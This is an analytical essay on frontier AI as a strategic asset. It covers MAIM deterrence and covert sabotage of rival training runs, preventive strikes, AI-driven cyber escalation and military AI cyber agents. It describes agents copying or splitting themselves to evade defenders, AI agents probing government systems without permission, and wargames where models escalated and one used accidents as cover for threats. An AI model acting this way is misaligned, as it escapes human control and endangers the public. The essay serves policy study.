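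OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position look less principled. In July the company said its existing Pentagon work excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these exclusions match the exceptions Anthropic had asked for. The exclusions may only restate existing law, in which case the Pentagon still decides what they mean. But if they go further, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly the terms it punished Anthropic for requesting, which makes Judge Lin's view that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic more convincing.

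Classing frontier models as weapons would strengthen the government's claim to set the terms of their use, because few people want arms makers to choose which wars their products are used in. It would do little to make the models more reliable. An army that forces a company to supply a model still needs that company's engineers to explain why it fails.

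## Whether strategic status invites a preventive attack

If a rival believes that an AI model could decide the balance of power, it has a reason to stop the developers before they finish. A preventive attack could involve bombing a data centre or hacking in to secretly sabotage a training run.

Even governments that want peace might consider such an attack. The security dilemma arises when one side's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Nobody can tell this about a state with a hacking model. If the NSA uses Mythos to close holes in American networks, Chinese spies lose access, and Washington can hack China with less fear of being hacked in return. From outside, the agency's guarded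 data center would look the same if it were planning an attack.

The commitment problem is that a state about to become much stronger can't credibly promise restraint, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, each could currently get half of it, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. One of them expects that a new model will soon let its rival take 90. It can expect 50 − 10 = 40 if it fights now, but only 10 if it waits. The rival would gladly promise to stay at 50, since a war would leave it with 40 too. But both know that in a year it could demand 90 anyway.

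### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for living with this problem is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence in the researchers' sense, not models like Mythos. A state that built superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

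Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures that a state could take against a rival's AI project. It would start with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by bribing or blackmailing insiders to tamper with the weights, or by having hackers degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the developer might never suspect sabotage. The next step is an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. If that failed, some leaders might consider bombing the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The most extreme measures are threats against targets unrelated to AI, and wider war.

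"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the standoff is unlikely to stay stable by itself. Each side has to know the steps by which the conflict could escalate and how ready the other is to take them, or it might mistake an attack on one AI project for the start of a war. The paper recommends that states improve their means of cyber sabotage so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. It also recommends inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary online services, and argues that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. It adds that states must keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom such threats might not deter.

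The last condition is that the projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. This condition conflicts with guarding models as strategic assets, because better security would keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. A rival that could no longer spoil a training run quietly would have to choose between doing nothing and making a more serious attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for protecting weights from terrorists, and a lab that did this well would probably shut out Chinese intelligence too.

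MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, both sides could wait because each threatened only to retaliate. A state practicing MAIM threatens to attack before its rival has harmed anyone, and has to decide when a research project has gone too far. The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers, while its answers to common questions say only that such a regime may soon exist. The second claim is more accurate, because a threat deters only governments that know about it, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have announced one.

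### When sabotage is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows what a government in this position has to weigh. Suppose it puts the loss from living at a rival's mercy at 1,000 units and gives the rival's project a 50 percent chance of success. It isn't sure that a finished model would really be decisive, so call its confidence in that q. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 0.5 × q × 1,000, or 500q. (To keep things simple, a model that isn't decisive costs it nothing.) An attack makes sense when

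chance that the attack works × 500q > cost of the attack + chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

The table puts the cost of retaliation at 400 units and compares two options.

| | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 30% | 80% |
| Expected loss it prevents | 150q | 400q |
| Cost of the attack | 5 | 20 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 5% × 400 = 20 | 60% × 400 = 240 |
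| Better than doing nothing if q exceeds | 25 ÷ 150 ≈ 17% | 260 ÷ 400 = 65% |

A government that is 10 percent confident leaves the project alone. At 30 percent, covert sabotage prevents an expected loss of 45 and causes a loss of 25, while a missile strike still causes a far larger loss than it prevents. At 70 percent, a strike is slightly better than doing nothing, but sabotage remains the better option until the government is about 94 percent confident.

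These numbers are invented, and the loss from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed 400. If it were 1,000, no level of confidence would justify the missile strike. The example still shows why security can backfire. If the developer makes covert sabotage impossible, the missile strike becomes the best option for a government that is 70 percent confident. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection to MAIM, warning that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

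RAND, an American research organisation, has published formal models of the same race. In one, each state decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. A government that fears its own project has less to gain from going to extremes to protect it.

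### What public claims do to the calculation

When a reporter asked Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). If Chinese officials took that literally, q would rise. In the example, an increase from 10 to 30 percent is enough to make covert sabotage worthwhile, even with no change in the American models.

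Publicly calling models strategic assets can also deter attacks, because it implies that the government will retaliate. If that raises the chance of retaliation against covert sabotage from 5 to 15 percent, the attacker's expected loss rises to 65, and at 30 percent confidence sabotage is no longer worthwhile. But the threat is less convincing against covert sabotage than against missiles, because the victim may not know who was responsible, or even that sabotage occurred. Claims that models are decisive are therefore more likely to provoke a covert attack than an open one.

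RAND researchers also concluded that leaders' beliefs matter. In *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes their warning that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they both expect an irreversible shift that leaves them at an enemy's mercy and think force could prevent it without a general war. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but may also make an attack more likely.

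Words probably matter less than conduct, since Chinese officials have heard Trump boast before. They may also doubt the technology. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that scepticism that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. This lowers the risk of a preventive attack for now. If the sceptics are wrong, though, they might all change their minds at about the same time, when sabotage would be one of the few responses still quick enough to work.

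### Red lines and hidden progress

A nuclear strike is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research on their successors and each generation speeds up the next. But developers already use models for part of their research, and no government has said how large a part would be too much. A state that waits for certainty may therefore act too late, though attacking early risks destroying something harmless.

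Critics drew different conclusions from such problems. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that MAIM would work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would threaten to sabotage an AI project that endangered their survival whether or not anyone had written a theory about it. They think the right measures could make that threat a stable deterrent. That is a good answer to people who blame the theory for the danger, but it doesn't tell a president at what point an AI project would provoke sabotage. Two governments could still agree on a rough threshold and leave the hard cases to inspectors, but that would be close to the negotiated limits that MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

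A red line is also useless if nobody can see a rival cross it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its engineers have just discovered a much better way to train a model. MAIM's proponents rely on spies for this, and write that a single zero-day in the iPhone or in Slack, an office chat program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. IAPS likewise thinks American projects probably can't keep their technical progress secret from China. It is less clear whether American spies can see as much in China, which matters because MAIM requires each side to be able to observe the other.

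Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a warning for AI from the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions differed only on the number of inspections. Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or secret tests, and Moscow would accept no more than three. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but kept testing underground. With AI, a rival can easily detect the building and its power supply, but is most worried about the research inside.

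Uncertainty about what AGI, or human-level AI, will do could make leaders more or less likely to attack. It could make the pressure to act especially strong, according to a RAND paper whose abstract Argentina's defence university reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

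### What an attack could destroy

Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that the cloud runs on data centres, which have physical locations that drones can hit. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that the Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March were part of a barrage in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. The strikes are therefore not a precedent for a preventive attack, but they do show that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action.

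Stopping an AI project is harder. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so if they store the copies elsewhere, a strike would destroy chips and perhaps months of work, but they would still have the model and know how to train it. RAND's researchers write, in a passage that Clark quotes, that AGI development "does not depend on a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes". That seems right about research as a whole, but it may be less true of a single enormous training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together. A state that lost its largest data centre would have trouble replacing it quickly.

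Secret sabotage avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer unaware of it may keep using corrupted data or software for months. But it is never guaranteed to work, and the saboteur may find it hard to tell whether it has.

An attack makes even less sense against a finished model. An attacker could not bomb every copy of Mythos Preview, and a rival that expects to match a model's hacking skill within four to seven months has little reason to risk a war over it. The argument for attacking applies only to a future model that would keep rivals from ever catching up.

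### Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes

Governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme more often than they have done it. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, some people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten war to keep the Soviet Union from getting one, but President Truman did not. In 1963 President Kennedy's officials asked Moscow whether it would help stop China's programme, and Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against a strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the next month. The United States has lived with a nuclear China for more than sixty years, which suggests that leaders can overestimate how decisive a rival's weapon will be.

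In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid turned a drifting effort into a determined secret weapons programme. That programme ended only with Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Israel's raid on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 worked better. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, Syria denied having had a reactor, and neither side had to escalate. As far as is publicly known, Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

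Fear of retaliation stopped another attack. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. The United States instead negotiated a freeze, which later broke down, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest match to the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because Iran's enemies used several of the steps against it. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had wrecked, then installed many more. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Iran responded with missiles, and inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Eight months later Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, in a much larger war.

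Preventive attacks have therefore sometimes delayed nuclear programmes but rarely ended them. The strike on Syria succeeded against a single isolated reactor, which the Syrian government couldn't easily replace and preferred not to discuss. An AI project is much more like Iran's programme, with many sites, trained staff and a government determined to rebuild. No state has yet bombed the nuclear programme of a rival that already had nuclear weapons, as both the United States and China do. This is the best reason to expect that neither will bomb the other's data centres, though it is little help in predicting secret sabotage, which Iran endured for years without going to war.

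A state that sabotages a rival's AI project without wanting a war still risks starting one by accident. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling that fits this danger, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, but each can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely.

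### Whether any lead is worth a war

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways pressure for preventive action could lead to war, and judges the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to start a war to preserve that monopoly than a state without AGI would be to start one to prevent it. The United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, which counts against this finding, but that is a single case. If the finding is right, people who worry about strategic status should worry less about China attacking first and more about what Washington would do to protect a lead it had called decisive.

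Some analysts in Washington have started to consider whether strategic status invites a preventive attack. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, former White House official Jacob Stokes recommends a planning exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describe missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, and suggest that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, though the article presents his proposals as a call for air strikes.

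The Chinese reaction shows how such an exercise can feed the security dilemma. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, points out that CNAS has long advised the US government and that its ideas could become official policy. Stokes was planning for a contingency, but the commentary treats his plan as evidence of American intentions. American readers would probably interpret a Chinese study of how to disable data centres in Virginia the same way.

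Stokes himself gives a good reason not to attack. He argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might not always be possible. That would also take time, which a rival could use to catch up or adapt. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence will do this work itself within a few years. Nobody can test that in advance, and scholars remain divided. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in many more hands. Only a threat to the nuclear balance would give a state much reason to attack a rival's data centres.

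Other writers would rather make a rival's success less dangerous than threaten to prevent it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In April 2026 RAND published a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries develop, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the example, resilience lowers the 1,000 units that a government expects to lose, so the government has less reason to attack at any level of confidence. Resilience would include patching hospitals and power grids, which threatens a rival much less than sabotage does. But a better-protected AI industry is also harder to sabotage, so Rideout would weaken the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, and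 a government would have to choose which of the two it trusts more.

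## Whether AI-run cyber operations make crises harder to control

When two rivals use AI models for hacking, one can harm the other without meaning to, whereas a government that sabotages a rival's AI project does so deliberately. Suppose the United States and China are in a standoff over Taiwan, and each has AI agents in the other's networks, mostly to read messages. An American agent looking for emails moves into a network that also carries orders to Chinese missile units. No American official chose this, but Chinese leaders have to decide how to interpret it while the two navies face each other.

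### Why hacking has seldom led to armed force

States have hacked each other for more than thirty years, and hardly any of it has led to shooting. In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published survey experiments in which Americans read about an attack on their country and said how it should respond. People were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. Schneider had earlier found similar caution in six war games at the US Naval War College. In five of them, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun.

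In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain more fully why cyberattacks tend not to escalate crises. Hackers need months to get into a good target, so a leader who wants to answer a provocation may have nothing ready. The damage is usually limited and temporary. Secrecy lets both sides play down what happened, and governments are used to being spied on. A cyberattack can also replace a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and American forces reportedly hacked Iranian military computers instead.

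Hacking has also had little effect on wars already under way. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with the fighting in eastern Ukraine and found almost no influence on the violence. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds that cyberattacks have helped on the battlefield only when the attacker was far stronger. It mentions the American operation in Venezuela, when Caracas briefly lost power as US forces flew in.

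One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire. The record also contains no cyberattack that killed thousands of people or disabled a nuclear-armed state's forces. It is good evidence of how governments react to moderate attacks by human hackers, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to anything worse.

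### How an intrusion could turn into a crisis

Cyber operations used to take long enough to prepare that leaders had time to change their minds. An AI agent can work through a network in hours, and if it reaches an unexpected system overnight, it may act before anyone can intervene. Automated defences could respond just as fast, and then the two programs would be reacting to each other. Trading programs did this on May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within an hour. Exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards, but the harm from a blackout can't be undone that way. However fast the attack, a president whose country loses its power grid can usually wait a week before retaliating. Speed is most dangerous when leaders fear that they will soon be unable to retaliate at all.

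AI also makes it easier to run many intrusions at once, and a risk that is acceptable for one intrusion may be too high across all of them. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious misunderstanding. With 20 intrusions, the chance of at least one is about 2 percent. With 2,000, it is about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, and a government that finds hundreds of harmless intrusions might become calmer about the next one.

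Victims can easily mistake spying for preparation to attack, a problem Ben Buchanan described in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). Investigators can sometimes tell the difference by finding a program that wipes disks or opens circuit breakers. An AI agent may not carry such a program, because it can write one when needed. The evidence of its purpose would then be in its instructions, on a computer in the attacker's country.

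The misunderstanding would be worst in networks that also serve nuclear forces. James Acton pointed out in 2018 that some American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. An enemy might interfere with them just to win a conventional battle, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Bahrami and colleagues note that in its 2022 nuclear review, the American government refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first because rivals were developing non-nuclear means of doing "strategic-level damage".

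Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this danger in a war game with 580 players, published in 2023. The greater danger came from players who had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system, because they became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players who feared that their own system had been hacked did not rush to use nuclear weapons. However, players with vulnerable systems were more inclined to let subordinates or machines decide on a launch. A model that is very good at finding flaws could make both problems worse, by giving one side more confidence and the other more reason to automate.

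Doubt over who attacked can also make a crisis worse. Analysts look for reused tools, language mistakes and working hours, but AI agents need not leave any of these clues, and two countries using the same open-weight model could leave similar traces. A third country might then provoke a conflict between two others by disguising its attack as the work of one of them. Russian hackers tried something like this in 2018, when they attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues pointing to North Korea. However, a government that isn't sure who attacked also has a good reason to wait before retaliating.

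Finally, an attacker may feel pressure to use its access to a system before the defender closes it. If defenders have a 10 percent chance of closing it each day, the access has a 48 percent chance of lasting a week. If AI raises the daily chance to 20 percent, the chance of lasting a week falls to 21 percent. A commander who needs the access for a possible war would then have a reason to strike early. But he would have less reason to hurry if the same models could find him another way in. The pressure is likely to be strongest when the access is hard to replace, for example because a human agent had to set it up from inside a base.

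### Which reasons for restraint would survive

AI most weakens the limits on cyberattacks that came from a shortage of skilled people. Bahrami and colleagues argue that most limits were of this kind, such as how fast analysts can study targets and how many campaigns a team can run. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. For example, if engineers can restore five substations a day, they can end a blackout when hackers disable three a day, but when hackers disable eight, the blackout keeps spreading even though each substation can still be repaired.

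This would remove the reassurance that cyber damage is temporary, but nobody has demonstrated it against a defended country. Bahrami works for a company that builds AI hacking agents, so she has some stake in the conclusion.

Other reasons for restraint would remain. A leader can still deny an operation or pretend not to have noticed one. People may also continue to see a cyberattack as less serious than a bomb, since Kreps and Schneider's explanation doesn't depend on the hacker being human. That perception could change after an AI attack that killed many people. AI therefore seems more likely to increase the number of dangerous incidents than to make leaders respond to each one with force.

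### Accidents in government systems

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, within hours of disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was also among the government systems that AI agents entered or probed without permission that year.

An accident like this can look a lot like espionage. Health insurance records can reveal the addresses, families and illnesses of soldiers and officials, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know. The traffic may come from rented cloud servers, which spies also use. Finding the culprit can take a long time. After hackers stole customer data from the Australian health insurer Medibank in October 2022, the government took fifteen months to name and sanction a Russian man.

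Officials also tend to suspect whoever they are already in conflict with. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of Pentagon computers, partly through a network in the United Arab Emirates. Some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who coached them. The Pentagon had time to find this out because the intruders did no serious damage.

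When AI agents carry out an intrusion, even the government of the country they came from may not know they were responsible. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, an American president could have sincerely but wrongly told Beijing that no American was involved. Once the truth came out, Chinese officials would have had less reason to believe his next denial.

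### Military AI cyber agents

An army could also build an agent that is meant to attack without further orders. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn about agents that plan and carry out whole operations by themselves. In their example, a government tells such an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's computers and steals documents showing that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It then wipes the records and their backups eight days before the vote.

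In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had used such an agent. They thought existing AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack, more or less independently, except the last, when the attacker decides what to do with the access. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this gap has probably narrowed.

Dubber and Lazar worry most about losing control of an AI agent. A malfunctioning drone eventually runs out of fuel, but a program can copy itself to other computers. They suggest that an agent could also split its model across many machines, forcing defenders to find every piece. They admit that slow connections between the machines would make such a model much less responsive. A large model also needs expensive chips, whose owners would probably notice the missing capacity or the electricity bill. Dubber and Lazar reply that companies have overlooked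 thefts of hundreds of gigabytes, and that the agent could leave only tiny programs on most machines. Because of these hardware needs, a small, specialised agent could more plausibly evade defenders than a frontier model could.

A "cyber dead hand" would be especially worrying in a crisis. This agent would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. A weak state might want one because it costs much less than a nuclear arsenal. But ships' anchors sometimes cut undersea cables, and an agent that had lost contact with its government might not be able to distinguish an accident from an invasion. The state would also have to plant the agent in foreign networks in advance, where someone could find it and mistake it for preparation to attack.

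### What models do in simulated crises

Models can also affect a crisis by advising the people who manage it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each of three starting situations ten times per model.

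All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of the actions of the four finished models, but about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual safety training and once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." Starting with a cyberattack made little difference to the finished models. Three of them escalated about as much as they did with no initial conflict, and Llama 2 escalated only slightly more.

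*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move war game between the United States and China. Models and people agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players. The models also failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences, so they were a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

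Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think such results have caused too much alarm. They reran part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each change they tried. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, and asking it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 percent. These results are useful, but they cover one small model, and the study did not measure whether countries that escalated less achieved their aims. A different instruction could probably also make a model more aggressive.

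In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models that had no deadline, but won 75 percent of its games with a deadline because it became far more willing to escalate.

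The rules explain part of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features.

The accidents in Payne's game are more relevant to AI-run hacking. The game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more severe one, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme action. Some models also tried to take advantage of their accidents. Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accident for part of a deliberate plan, which would provide cover for Claude's next nuclear threat.

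*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different countries in the deciding role, and asked every resulting question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, although threats were much more common. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. A model that used nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in about 45 percent of games that long.

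The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, so two officers who ask a model the same question may get different advice. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some such differences may reflect real strategy.

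Even the language a model is used in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) ran nine models 30 times in each of several versions of a game where a nuclear strike always won and the enemy couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models usually launched in every language. Touchent presented the decision as a board-game move because some models refused to answer when asked directly, so the launch rates probably overstate how often the models would recommend a real strike.

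Other research finds the models less warlike. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis scenarios. The models' choices were close to the humans' at first but diverged in later rounds, and the models mostly justified their actions by appealing to stability and cooperation.

These games can show that a model gives inconsistent advice or changes its behaviour under a deadline, which a defence ministry should know before buying it. They can't show what a government would do, because a real leader may be frightened, ask for more information or phone the enemy, and most of the games offer few such choices. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) doesn't claim that its models behave as leaders or states would. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers have also said that people will keep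 control of nuclear weapons. No agent in these games hacks anything, so the games test for bad advice much better than for runaway operations.

### Approval, off-limits targets and direct lines

Human approval would help most just before an agent moves from reading a network to damaging it. A government could let agents spy within set limits but require a named officer to approve anything that deletes data or switches off equipment. For networks that may serve nuclear forces, the officer would have to give approval before the agent enters. The officer also needs time to consider each request. Someone who receives 300 in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each and will probably start approving them by habit. Rivera and colleagues raise the same worry about leaders who follow a model's advice with little thought.

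A government can also put targets off limits for its own agents without waiting for a treaty. It should block the connections as well as instruct the agent to avoid them, since agents have attacked targets outside their instructions before. The list of blocked targets will have gaps because nuclear networks are not openly identified. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on military cyber agents would work, because states can hide them and can't prove what they have without revealing the flaws they use. They would rather keep such agents from spreading, build AI defences against them, and give power and water systems manual controls. Manual controls would also help in a crisis, because a government that can keep the water running has less reason to retaliate immediately.

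Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear crisis links for cyber incidents too, and the Obama administration used one in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could serve the same purpose. But these channels help only if the government using them knows what happened. Governments would need complete records of what their own AI agents did, and each AI company would have to be able to tell them within hours, even at night, whether an agent in a foreign network was its own.
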